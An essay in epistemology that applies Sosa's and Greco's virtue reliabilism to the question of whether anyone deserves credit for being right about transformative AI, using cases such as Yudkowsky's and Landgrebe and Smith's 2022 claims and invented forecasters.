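# Virtue reliabilism and whether anyone can be credited with competence about transformative AI

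## Background: being right, being competent, and being known to be competent

Defenders of virtue reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, hold that a person deserves credit for believing a truth, and so knows it, only if she reached it through a reliable ability of her own. They developed the theory using examples such as eyesight, memory and archery, where people make thousands of attempts and soon see which ones succeeded. The theory is harder to apply to judgments about advanced artificial intelligence, because the people who make them disagree sharply and nobody will ever be able to check some of the most important ones.

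Two answers from 2022 show how wide the disagreement is. On 5 June Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of machine intelligence for about two decades, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is, roughly, AI that can match humans across the whole range of intellectual work. Yudkowsky argues that if people build it by anything like present methods, it will almost certainly kill everyone. He thinks safety is possible in principle, and writes that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. But he argues that they have no such textbook and must succeed on the first attempt at which failure is fatal.

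Eleven weeks later the philosopher Barry Smith gave the opposite answer. "An AGI is impossible," he said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith claim that the only way to engineer an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. They argue that emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave, and that nobody can construct such a model for a complex system like the brain. They put AGI in the same class as the perpetual motion machine and tell worried readers to relax.

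If Smith or Yudkowsky is right, he does not necessarily deserve credit for it. Only a few answers are available, and each has supporters, so somebody was bound to pick the true one. Confidence cannot settle whether the credit is deserved, since both men have plenty of it. Their credentials help only a little, because they show long acquaintance with the subject rather than a habit of getting it right. Smith is among the most cited living philosophers, his co-author Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company, and Yudkowsky has spent most of his working life on this problem.

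### From reliable processes to reliable people

Reliabilism is the older and simpler idea. Alvin Goldman gave it its standard form in 1979, when he proposed that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) recounts that Goldman began from the observation that the cause of a belief matters. Suppose Arthur justifiably believes two things from which a third follows, but he believes the third only because he hopes it is true. The good argument he has does not justify that belief, because it played no part in producing it. Hoping, guessing and hasty generalising often lead people wrong, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead them right. Goldman left the required success rate vague, but it can be below 100 percent and must be well above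 half. He also required that the premises of an inferred belief be justified themselves.

That last condition bears on both 2022 answers, since both rest on long arguments. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion follows from their premises, so whether they meet the condition depends on how they came to accept those premises, especially the claims that emulating the brain is the only route to AGI and that no predictive model of a complex system is possible.

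Virtue reliabilists, chiefly Ernest Sosa and John Greco, keep the demand for reliability and add that the reliability must belong to the person. A pupil who copies the best student's chemistry answers is using a reliable method, but no teacher would credit him with knowing chemistry. He lacks a competence, which Greco calls an ability. A competence is a disposition to succeed reliably enough at a given aim when one tries in suitable conditions. Sosa calls a belief apt when it is true because the believer formed it competently, and Greco says a person deserves credit for a success that comes from ability. Virtue responsibilists, the other main camp in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, focus instead on cultivated traits such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness, which a person might have in full and still be hopeless at predicting technology.

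Some process reliabilists doubt that appealing to competences instead of processes changes much. They argue that a competence is either a general tendency to be right about some subject, which cannot explain why a particular belief is a good one, or a tendency to be right when using a certain method, which is a reliable process under another name. The second option also faces an old difficulty, the generality problem. If a man looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes he sees a maple, we can describe what he is doing as seeing, recognising trees, or recognising maples in good light, and each description has its own success rate. This is mostly a philosophical puzzle in the case of maples, but it has practical consequences for AI. Smith's belief is at once a piece of philosophical argument, a judgment about the limits of mathematics and a prediction about technology, and there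 is no reason to expect people to be equally good at all three.

### Three questions about one basketball player

Goldman's basketball example helps separate several things people mean when they ask whether someone is competent. Geraldine shoots baskets in a gym while her friend Henry watches her sink more than 80 percent of her shots. We can ask whether Geraldine is competent, whether Henry has grounds to attribute competence to her, and whether she can know that she is competent.

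Geraldine's competence depends only on how her throws would turn out over many tries in ordinary conditions. She would have it even if she had practised every night in an empty gym and told nobody.

Whether Henry can attribute competence to the player depends on what he has seen. Goldman's point is that Henry can rightly call her method reliable without understanding how it works or being able to describe her grip or her angle. But he does need to see enough throws. A player who hits only half her shots will still make at least four out of five nearly one time in five, so a short run of success is weak evidence. She will make at least 40 out of 50 less than once in 80,000 sets of 50. Henry may also see a competent player only on a bad day and wrongly conclude that she has no competence.

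Geraldine normally has all of Henry's evidence that she is skilled, and more, because she watches the ball drop. If a curtain hid the hoop and the sound were deadened, she might keep her skill, at least for a while, but she would have no way to tell that she had it. Laurence BonJour imagined a purer case. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no evidence for or against his having the power, and one day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour meant this as an objection to reliabilism, since Norman's belief seems unjustified although a reliable process produced it. Whether or not the objection succeeds, Norman has an accurate faculty and no idea that he has it.

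Jonathan Vogel's story of Roxanne suggests that Geraldine could not get round the curtain by relying on her own sense of how each throw went. Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge reads, though she has no prior reason to trust it. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge was right that time. After many such cases, she infers that the gauge is reliable, but she has checked it only against itself. A judge who confirms her own good judgment by consulting it again is in the same position.

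Goldman later answered the Norman case with a theory of how people give credit for beliefs. On this account, people keep mental lists of methods that have worked well and methods that have worked badly, and they class a new belief by the method it came from or most resembles. Norman's gift resembles extra-sensory perception, so they give him no credit, even after being told that it works. If people give credit this way, someone who foresees an unprecedented technology has a similar problem. Her method has no record of its own, so listeners will judge it by what it reminds them of, which may be engineering forecasts for one listener and failed prophecies of doom for another.

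### What "transformative AI" means

Much of the argument about AI's future concerns systems that need not be AGI at all. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since this leaves a great deal to the reader's judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which a technology meets by fitting any one of these descriptions:

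- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could perform, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

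In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser wrote that readers kept taking the term to mean a smaller change than he intended. He blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. To show the size he meant, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

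A system can be transformative in this sense while lacking many human abilities. One that could only read the scientific literature and design experiments would qualify if it sped up science enough. So transformative AI may still be possible even if Landgrebe and Smith's argument against AGI succeeds.

### Which judgments ever get an answer

People who make judgments about transformative AI get outcome feedback on some of them, meaning that they learn how the matter they judged turned out. A general lack of feedback is therefore not a reason to dismiss every such judgment. Outcome feedback can train a judge and give other people a way to test her. How much of it there is depends on what kind of claim she is making.

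Forecasts of AI milestones get plenty of feedback. In mid-2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts when AI would be able to write a high-school history essay, among other things, and they expected it to take years. ChatGPT came out a few months later, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out. Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks, including AI. By mid-2025 it could grade them on 38 near-term questions, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Someone who makes many such predictions is in something like Geraldine's position, with the hoop in view. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that skill at these predictions may not carry over to larger questions.

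Predictions of when transformative AI or AGI will arrive resolve late, and only once. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more, and the twenty years end in 2036. Even then, one outcome will be weak evidence of competence, just as a single hit is only 1.6 times as likely from a shooter who hits 80 percent of her shots as from one who hits half. An estimate of "at least 10 percent" is also compatible with either outcome. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Anyone grading such predictions therefore has to specify beforehand which event counts.

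Feedback on arrival dates is also uneven, because short forecasts can be checked sooner. Elon Musk predicted in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. That period has ended, and Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026 some leaders of the top AI laboratories expected AGI in one to four years. Someone who predicted 2060 has not yet had a comparable chance to be wrong.

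Conditional claims may never resolve. If someone says that an international pause on AI training would prevent a disaster and no pause takes place, she learns nothing about whether she was right. If one does take place, she can see what followed but only estimate what would have happened without it. Sarma and colleagues urge forecasters to ask more conditional questions, such as how timelines would shift under different strategies, because those are the forecasts a government can use. But most of these forecasts are never checked against an outcome, because a government that picks one strategy leaves the conditions of the others unmet. Yudkowsky's prediction that AGI would kill everyone is also conditional, since it depends on somebody building AGI. If Smith is right that nobody ever will, the prediction will never be tested, though it could still be true.

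Extinction is the extreme case, because it leaves nobody to learn from it. This point is central to *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky observes that people normally solve hard problems through repeated failure, and that here "we don't get to try again". He grants that weaker systems can supply some evidence beforehand, but he expects many of the fatal problems to appear only at capability levels where a mistake is already lethal. Survival also teaches less than one might hope, because anyone alive to check the record will find that humanity survived, however large the risk was.

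Events could discredit either Yudkowsky or Smith, but they could not show anyone that he was right. If people build AGI with present methods and survive, they will have strong evidence against Yudkowsky's very confident prediction of doom, but if he is right, nobody will be alive to confirm it. One working AGI would refute Smith's "never", but no date will arrive on which it has come true. Any grounds for crediting either man with competence must therefore come from something other than the outcome he predicted.

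## Sosa's account: belief that is true because competent

Looking for such grounds requires knowing what a competence is and when a belief is true because of one. Ernest Sosa has worked on both problems for more than forty years. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, an overview of his work, he first suggested in the last few paragraphs of a 1980 article that a belief gets its good standing from the intellectual virtue that produced it. In a 2007 book, he introduced the example of an archer that he now uses to explain the idea.

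### Grading an archer's shot

Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, grades an archer's shot in three ways. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill. Sosa thinks that performances with an aim can generally be graded this way, and that belief is a performance that aims at truth. So a belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it is competently formed, and apt if it is true because it is competently formed. Sosa calls apt belief "animal knowledge", the basic kind of knowledge that requires no reflection on one's own abilities.

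Accuracy and skill can occur separately, since a clumsy tennis player will sometimes hit an ace and a champion will sometimes miss. Sosa's more interesting case is a shot that has both and still isn't apt. An expert archer releases the arrow well, but a gust of wind pushes it off course, so that it would miss the target altogether. Then a second gust pushes it back and it hits the bull's-eye. In a footnote, Sosa adds that the shot itself manifests the archer's competence, since the arrow left the bow at an angle and speed that would have taken it to the bull's-eye in normal conditions. But the accuracy of the shot does not manifest that competence, because the arrow would have missed the target without the second gust.

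Philosophers had already seen this pattern in beliefs. Many had taken knowledge to be justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963. In one, a man applying for a job has strong evidence that a rival will get it and that the rival has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But the applicant gets the job himself, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His conclusion was justified and true, but it wasn't knowledge.

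The misleading evidence about the rival corresponds to the first gust, since it should have left the applicant with a false belief, and the coins in his own pocket correspond to the second, which made the belief true after all. Sosa points out that demanding more competence from the applicant would not help, because people can competently believe something false and then competently deduce from it a conclusion that happens to be true. Such a conclusion is competent and true but still isn't knowledge. It lacks a connection between the competence and the truth, which Sosa means aptness to supply.

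Some luck is compatible with aptness, however. Sosa (2010), in *Replies to My Critics*, describes someone looking at a coloured surface while a hidden joker controls both the surface and the lamp. The joker could just as easily show her a red surface in white light or a white surface in red light, and she could not tell the difference. In fact the surface is red and the light is white. Sosa counts her belief that it is red as apt because she got it right by using her colour vision in suitable light, even though the light could easily have been bad. He has said the same of someone who sees the one real barn among many fakes, a verdict Greco rejects. So a person can still get credit for being right when luck put her in good conditions. She loses the credit only if luck, rather than her competence, explains why she is right once she is in those conditions.

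### What a competence is made of

Since a competence is a disposition, Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling, in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*, express it as a conditional with a probability attached: if the archer aims at the target, he will hit the bull's-eye with a probability of, say, 0.5. Nearly everyone who picks up a bow has some probability of hitting, so Sosa adds a threshold, and a disposition that falls below it is no competence at all. In symbols, a person has a competence if

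Pr(success | she tries, in shape H and situation I) ≥ t

where H is a range of states she might be in, I is a range of outside circumstances, and t is the threshold.

The threshold can be below one half, as it is for this archer, because bull's-eyes are hard to hit. In *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing*, Carter notes that what is reliable enough varies from one field to another, and cites Sosa's remarks on basketball. Players know roughly where the threshold lies, but they adjust it for where their teammates are, how much time is left, and whether the shot is worth three points.

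The threshold for beliefs is harder to locate. In an interview with Marshall (2016), *The Virtue Epistemologists*, Sosa suggests that ordinary knowledge has a minimum standard that all humans share, because they have to depend on one another. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions needs some assurance that what strangers believe is usually true. People also depend on their own stored beliefs long after they have forgotten the evidence for them. Sosa sets aside scientific, legal and medical knowledge as separate varieties. He also doubts that anyone can state the ordinary standard, except trivially.

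How good a competence is depends on its range as well as its reliability. Sosa remarks that an archer could become superbly reliable by shooting only at targets a foot away, but this competence would be unimpressive because it is so narrow. Similarly, a forecaster who answers only nearly settled questions may have an excellent success rate, but that doesn't show she is good at forecasting in general.

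In one place Sosa lets the threshold drop almost to nothing. A swimmer lost at sea arbitrarily picks one of 360 directions and reaches land. Sosa says this success is apt to some small degree, since the swimmer at least had the sense not to swim in circles. Buhr and colleagues understandably find this puzzling. Sosa introduced aptness to separate competence from luck, and the swimmer owes nearly everything to luck. The case is less of a problem for Sosa if aptness comes in degrees and the swimmer's degree is far too low for knowledge in the ordinary sense, but then his account depends mostly on the threshold.

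The letters H and I in the formula stand for two of the three parts into which Sosa divides a complete competence, and he explains all three using the example of a driver. The seat is the driver's lasting skill, which is in her brain, nervous system and body. She keeps it even while asleep or drunk. The shape is her present state, and to drive well she must be awake, sober and alert. The situation is everything outside her that matters, such as the road surface and the lighting. Sosa calls the seat alone her innermost competence, the seat and shape together her inner competence, and all three her complete competence.

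Buhr and colleagues defend the distinction between skill and shape against the objection that a drunk driver has simply lost her skill for the evening. They point out that an archer needs years of training to acquire his skill, but if drink has spoiled his aim, he only needs to sober up. The distinction between shape and situation is useful for a similar reason. A person with good colour vision makes many mistakes in bad light, but as Sosa says, the bad light takes away her complete competence and doesn't count against her eyesight.

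For a forecaster, the seat might be her knowledge of the subject and her habits of inference. Her shape would include being rested and calm. Her situation would include the quality of the evidence available to her and the regularity of what she is forecasting. A run of bad forecasts could come from a fault in any of the three, but only a fault in the seat would show that she lacks the skill.

### Who decides which conditions count

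A driver who is reliable on dry roads may be unreliable on ice, and no driver is reliable under water. There are so many combinations of shape and situation that almost anyone would be reliable in some of them. If they all counted, calling someone competent would be no compliment.

Sosa holds that a disposition is a competence only relative to a prior selection of shapes and situations, and that the norms of the domain determine that selection. He writes in his 2017 textbook *Epistemology* that the appropriate pairs of shape and situation "will, of course, vary from domain to domain of performance". J. Adam Carter, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, takes this to depend on what a community cares about. Nobody tests a driver by having her drive drunk along the seabed, because no community values driving well in those conditions.

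The norms can also rule out reliable dispositions. Lance Armstrong, when drugged, was strongly disposed to win cycle races, but Sosa denies that this disposition was a competence. Carter is less sure. He thinks that whether a drug-enhanced disposition is a competence may also depend on how the person uses the drug.

He also raises a larger worry. If a community's values help to decide what counts as a competence, and knowledge requires competence, then what people know depends partly on what they care about. This is in tension with Sosa's wish to keep practical concerns out of the theory of knowledge, which Sosa describes as "sealed against practical incursions" in a passage quoted in Greco's review of his 2021 book, *Epistemic Explanations*. Perhaps the two can be reconciled if a community's interests determine which competences there are, much as they determine which sports there are, but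 not whether a particular belief is apt.

Even on this friendly reading, someone must have selected H and I. Driving examiners have long experience of what counts as a fair test, and most drivers would accept their choice of roads and weather. Without such a selection, the statement that someone is a competent judge has no definite content.

### What it means for success to manifest competence

Sosa requires that an apt belief's success manifest the believer's competence. This is a stronger condition than that her competence cause her to be right, as the arrow in the wind shows. The archer's skill is one of the causes of the hit, since the same two gusts would have carried a badly aimed arrow somewhere else. But Sosa holds, as Buhr and colleagues report, that a success may derive from competence "deviantly, by luck", and such a success does not manifest the competence.

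The word "manifest" comes from the philosophy of dispositions. Hazlett (2015), in *The Normativity of Mind-World Relations*, explains it with a fragile glass. If the glass falls and shatters, the shattering manifests its fragility. Now suppose that someone who hates fragile things destroys the glass with a zapper just as it lands. The glass still breaks because it is fragile, since he would have left a sturdy one alone, but the breaking does not manifest its fragility. Sosa wants the same distinction for belief. In the good case, the truth of a belief manifests the believer's competence, as the ordinary shattering manifests the fragility of the glass.

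Some philosophers doubt that this explains anything. Discussing Sosa's 2007 book, Duncan Pritchard asks what it means for a success to occur because of a competence, and observes that "Sosa does not say". He thinks the natural reading is that competence is the best explanation of the success, which is how Greco reads it, but he adds that Sosa's own view appeals to the idea of a power. Hazlett describes the underlying fear that the account is circular. If a philosopher says that knowledge is true belief that competence causes in the right way, and the right way turns out to be whichever way produces knowledge, then the account is circular. Replacing "causes in the right way" with "manifests" might only hide the circle.

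According to Hazlett, Sosa replies by comparing manifestation with etiquette. Members of a community can tell polite behaviour from rude without a full written rule, and they likewise share an unwritten sense of which conditions are normal for a glass to break in or an arrow to fly in. A disposition manifests itself when it produces its effect in those conditions. Communities have good reason to distinguish normal conditions from abnormal ones, because the distinction helps them decide whom to credit, blame and trust.

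The reply has some force. People need the notion of manifestation for glasses, poisons and archers anyway, so a theory of knowledge that uses it has nothing extra to explain. And everyone finds the double gust easy to judge. But an unwritten convention can settle only cases on which people already agree. Where they have no shared sense of what is normal, Sosa's reply gives them no way to tell whether a success manifested a competence.

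Hazlett also doubts that apt belief is better than belief that is true by luck just because it is useful to distinguish them. It is useful to tell hawks from handsaws, he says, but that does not make hawks better than handsaws. Sosa thinks apt belief is better because succeeding through competence is a better performance than succeeding by luck, whether or not the result is worth having. A murderer's shot, for example, can be excellent as a shot. Similarly, an apt belief about the number of grains in a handful of sand is a good performance, even though the question is hardly worth asking.

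### Four forecasters and one gold medal

The following example is invented, except for its outcome. In early 2022 four people consider whether an AI system will perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. For simplicity, each answers only yes or no. The correct answer was yes. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold, with proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose.

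Agnes says yes because she tossed a coin. She may know a great deal about AI, but she made no use of it.

Bill says yes after careful work. A colleague he has every reason to trust has shown him results from a program that searches for formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. The program appears to solve a third of past Olympiad problems already and to be improving fast. Bill considers how earlier programs of this kind developed and concludes that this one will reach gold in time. He does not know that the results are worthless because the solutions had leaked into the program's data. Its makers soon abandon it, and his answer turns out to be true because language models, which he had not considered, reach gold instead.

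Cora also says yes after careful work. She has noticed that language models get better at mathematics as they grow and better still when they write out their steps, and that several rich companies have reason to push both trends further. She expects these causes to be enough by 2025, and they are.

Dan looks at the same evidence as Cora and is just as good at answering this kind of question. He gives more weight to how badly the models of 2022 handle problems that need a long, original argument. This is a sensible reading of the evidence, and it leads him to answer no.

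| Forecaster | Answer | Accurate | Adroit | Apt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cora | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dan | No | No | Yes | No |

In the table, Bill, Cora and Dan are all assumed to have a real competence for questions of this sort. Like the archer in the wind, Bill had the skill and was in good shape, but the false report had spoiled his situation. Dan's situation was as good as Cora's, but he was wrong because even a competence well above the threshold sometimes fails.

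To somebody who knows only the answers and the outcome, Agnes, Bill and Cora look alike, and Dan looks worse than all of them. One right answer, like one successful basketball shot, is weak evidence of competence, and it is especially likely to mislead when competent forecasters are rare. Suppose that 20 out of 100 forecasters are competent and give the right answer 80 percent of the time, while the other 80 toss coins. On average, 16 of the competent forecasters and 40 of the coin-tossers will be right. An observer who picks everyone who was right will then select 56 people, 40 of whom were guessing, and exclude four competent forecasters.

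The observer could do better by asking the forecasters in 2022 how they reached their answers. This would expose Agnes, if she is honest. But Bill and Cora can both give good reasons, so to tell them apart the observer has to find out how AI reached gold and compare it with what each of them expected. Bill can't do this in advance either. In 2022 his position feels to him just as Cora's feels to her. In 2025 he will probably take the result as a vindication, unless somebody tells him about the leaked solutions.

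How much this matters depends on what the observer wants. If she wants to give credit for the 2022 answer, only Cora deserves it. If she wants advice on the next question, Bill and Dan should be as useful to her as Cora, because a fluke and a miss do not change their competence. Someone can therefore be a good judge despite having answered a famous question correctly by luck, or having answered it wrongly.

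The table does not cover every case. Suppose Bill had never seen the false report, and had plotted the scores of AI systems on mathematics tests and extended the line to 2025, with no view about which kind of system would win. His success might seem apt, since he was good at reading trends and the trend held. The case is harder if he also believed, wrongly, that formal proof search drove the trend. Some people would still give him the credit, and others would say he was lucky that something else kept the line going. Archers agree that two opposite gusts are abnormal, but forecasters have no comparable agreement about how wrong a person can be about the method and still deserve credit for the date.

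## Greco's account: success from ability, and who deserves the credit

John Greco would approach the puzzle about Bill's trend line by asking why Bill was right. Like Sosa, Greco (2010) treats knowing as one kind of success through ability, a view he sets out in *Knowledge as success from ability*, the opening chapter of *Achieving Knowledge*. But he defines ability by what happens across possible worlds, and he treats credit as a matter of causal explanation. Both choices lead him to verdicts that Sosa rejects.

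### What counts as an ability

On Greco's definition, which Vetter quotes in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, a person has the ability to achieve a result R, in conditions C and relative to an environment E, if she usually achieves R in the close possible worlds where C and E both hold. His example is the baseball player Derek Jeter, who can hit baseballs in good light in an ordinary ballpark. Jeter's misses in the dark would not count against that ability, and he presumably has no such ability in a war zone, where he would be too distracted.

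A possible world is a complete way that things might have gone. Greco (2015), in *Post-Gettier Epistemology*, orders these worlds by their similarity to the actual one. A world in which a driver left home five minutes later is close, and one in which a demon feeds her illusions is far away. So her abilities depend on how she would do in situations that could easily have arisen, as well as on how she does in the actual one.

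Two invented forecasters illustrate this. Frank always predicts that AI will advance faster than most people expect. Ellen follows the evidence and would change her forecasts if progress slowed. Suppose there are 100 close possible worlds, some with fast progress and some with slow, though nobody can really count possible worlds.

| | Right in fast worlds | Right in slow worlds | Overall, if 40 worlds are fast | Overall, if 90 worlds are fast |
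|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 90% | 20% | 48% | 83% |
| Ellen | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If progress is fast, Frank will have the better record. But whether he has an ability depends on how easily progress could have been slow, and we can't tell that from his record, because all of it comes from a world where progress was fast. One could also credit Frank with an ability by including fast progress in the environment E, but how to choose the relevant environment is a separate problem.

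### Credit as explanation

In a later chapter of the book, *The nature of knowledge* (2010), Greco says a person knows something when she believes the truth because her belief comes from intellectual ability. He intends "because" to mark a causal explanation.

Any success has many causes, so the ability has to stand out among them. A review of Greco's *Achieving Knowledge* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* illustrates this with a house that burns down after a guest knocks over a candle. The fire also needed oxygen and a house not built entirely of brick, but people still name the guest as the cause. Philosophers have long disagreed about how people single out one cause, but Greco thinks our ordinary grasp of this is firm enough for his purpose.

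This gives a clear answer about the first version of Bill's case, with the false report about formal proof search. His careful work explains why he held his belief, but the rise of language models explains why it was true. The version with the trend line remains hard because the explanation of his success depends on what one wants to know. An investor who cared only about the date might say that Bill's skill with trends explains it, while an engineer who wanted to know which kind of system to build would say that he got lucky.

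Sosa's test, that the success must manifest the competence, can give a different result from Greco's. Kelp (2013), in *Knowledge*, describes an archer whose helper has a wind machine. When a strong wind blows the arrow off course, the helper blows it back, but only if the archer shot competently. The archer's skill is a large part of why the arrow hits, so an explanatory account can give him substantial credit. For Sosa the shot is not apt, because the winds were not normal.

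### One real barn among the fakes

The two philosophers disagree in the other direction about a case that Goldman published in 1976. A man driving through the country sees a barn in good light and believes it is a barn. He is right, but the local people have filled the area with barn fronts that look the same from the road, and he happens to be looking at the only real barn.

Sosa gives the driver credit. As Kelp explains, Sosa compares him to an archer who shoots in still air on a day when it could easily have been windy. The archer's shot is still apt, and so is the driver's belief. Sosa says the driver has animal knowledge but lacks reflective knowledge, which would require a second apt belief about the first.

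Greco gives the driver no credit, because an ability is relative to an environment. If there are 19 fakes for every real barn, the driver's habit of believing that whatever looks like a barn is one would succeed one time in 20. He has good eyesight, but in that area he has no ability to recognise barns.

Turri's *Knowledge as Achievement, More or Less* retells a case from Pritchard that is awkward for this verdict. An archer picks a target at random from hundreds and hits the bull's-eye. He does not know that every other target has a force field that would have repelled his arrow. Most people would still call the hit his achievement, although he could easily have failed. Pritchard concludes that knowledge needs something more than achievement. Littlejohn (2014) defends virtue reliabilism in *Fake barns and false dilemmas*, replying that such objections rest on mistakes about what an ability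 is.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece describes the reverse case, a county with one fake barn and many real ones. A driver there would nearly always be right when she thought she saw a barn. But Greco sometimes describes the relevant ability as telling real barns from fakes, and this driver could not do that either. If a single fake is enough to destroy the ability, nobody knows that she has been handed a twenty-dollar bill, since good counterfeits are in circulation. Greco's account works better if it defines the ability by how often the driver is right.

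The same thing can happen to a careful forecaster. In 2022 an analyst looks at a chart of rising AI scores on one test, predicts that the rise will continue, and is right. Most of the other charts she could have picked looked just as steady but were about to flatten. Sosa can credit her prediction, while Greco would say that she had no ability to predict from such charts. Greco's verdict is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on her next prediction, because her next chart will probably come from the same group.

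### The visitor to Chicago

Cases like the barn push Greco towards a strict notion of credit, but Jennifer Lackey objects that a strict notion excludes ordinary knowledge that people get from one another. In *Knowledge and credit*, Lackey (2008) describes Morris, who arrives at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. She has lived in the city all her life and correctly tells him that it is two blocks east, and he believes her at once. Lackey thinks Morris now knows where the tower is, but the passer-by's familiarity with the city explains why he is right. If so, people can know things without deserving credit for them, and the theory is false.

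She then compares Morris with the driver, whose eyesight does far more to explain his true belief than Morris's choice of informant does to explain Morris's. So any notion of credit lenient enough to include Morris must also include the driver. Sosa can accept that result, because he already grants the driver animal knowledge, but Greco cannot.

One response is to deny that Morris knows. Wayne Riggs, another defender of the credit view, calls it terrible practice to believe a stranger picked at random. Greco first replied, in 2007, that Morris does deserve credit if he can tell good informants from bad ones. Lackey answers that Morris can avoid drunks and toddlers but, like almost everyone, cannot tell an honest resident from a plausible liar or from someone with no sense of direction. When a woman on a plane says she is a nurse with three children, the passenger beside her has no way to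 detect a lie. If knowledge required that skill, people would know much less than they think.

Greco also argued that credit can be shared, and that a person can still deserve credit when someone else's performance was outstanding. Lackey agrees that people can share credit but denies that a share is enough for knowledge. In her example, Nolan looks at a field and believes that there are two sheep in it. He sees one sheep and a goat that the farmer has dressed up for Halloween, but a second sheep is hidden behind a rock. Nolan deserves part of the credit for being right, since he recognised one sheep, but he does not know that there are two.

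Greco (2012), in *A (Different) Virtue Epistemology*, accepts that the existing accounts of credit cannot answer this objection and proposes a new account. The ability has to contribute in a way that would regularly give people the information they need, and the size of its contribution does not matter. Morris knows, because asking a local adult usually gets travellers where they are going. Nolan does not know, since mistaking goats for sheep does not usually produce a correct count. This is a good answer to the dilemma, in which credit is a matter of degree. But it makes Morris's knowledge depend heavily on the general honesty and competence of people in Chicago.

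In his 2020 book, *The Transmission of Knowledge*, Greco distinguishes transmitting knowledge from producing it. When one person tells another something, the two act together, as when one player passes a ball and another catches it, and the success is due to their joint effort. Morris does not need to have found the tower himself, but the passer-by must know where it is, since she cannot pass on knowledge she does not have.

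### A borrowed view of AI risk

Hana, an invented civil servant, believes that people will lose control of an advanced AI system before 2050. She has no technical training and formed her view by reading forecasts from researchers with good reputations. Suppose she is right.

By Lackey's reasoning, Hana deserves little credit. That would not matter much if somebody else deserved the rest, as the passer-by does in Morris's case, having seen the tower many times. But Hana's belief may not trace back to anyone like that. The researchers she reads may have relied on surveys, and the people who answered the surveys may have relied on what their colleagues were saying, so everyone in the chain could be in Morris's position. On Greco's 2020 account, these people can then pass the belief on through trust, but their trust cannot turn the belief into knowledge.

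The 2012 account raises the question of whether believing well-regarded forecasters regularly gives people the truth about matters like this one. Travellers know from plenty of experience that asking for directions usually works, but nobody has comparable experience with forecasts of losing control of AI.

Hana could also easily have read something else. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the forecast date for the full automation of labour was much later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task. A reader who saw only the earlier date would probably be more worried than one who saw only the later. So even if Hana's belief is true, in some close worlds the same way of forming beliefs leads her to a different belief.

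Lackey allows that a hearer earns more credit by choosing her sources well, as when a patient looks into a doctor's background before consulting him. Hana could likewise find out how her forecasters reached their numbers and how they did on earlier questions. This would strengthen her claim to credit only if forecasters with the qualities she looked for are more likely to be right about losing control of AI.

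### Flagging good informants

Greco draws on Edward Craig's book *Knowledge and the State of Nature* when he discusses what people need from information. Craig proposed that philosophers ask what the concept of knowledge is for and work out from that what it must be like. As Greco reports it, Craig's answer is that people depend on one another for information and need a way to flag good information and good sources. On this view, saying that someone knows something tells others that they can act on her word.

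Greco uses one of Craig's examples to show what makes a good source of information. A man on an African plain asks a friend up a tree whether there are predators nearby. The friend should be right, and he should also be hard to fool in situations that could easily arise, so that he would see a lion if one walked into the area. He can be a good source even if a demon could deceive him.

Greco adds a case in which a poor informant gives a correct answer. Ten assassins could easily have joined a group of people, though none has. The informant would recognise the one most likely to turn up, but not the other nine. He correctly says that no assassins are present, but he would have said the same in most of the close possible worlds where one was. An engineer who can recognise only the most familiar way an AI system can fail is in the same position when she correctly declares a system safe.

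The friend in the tree is useful because the man on the ground can see that he is up there. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece describes someone nobody could use in this way. Kidnappers lower a man into a dark mine because a few people from his region can pick out rock that contains gold without seeing it. He fills a sack by following his hunches, but the shaft collapses and he dies without learning that he has the gift and that every rock in the sack contains gold. The reviewer expects Greco to say that the man knew which rocks to pick, and wonders what good that knowledge would do him.

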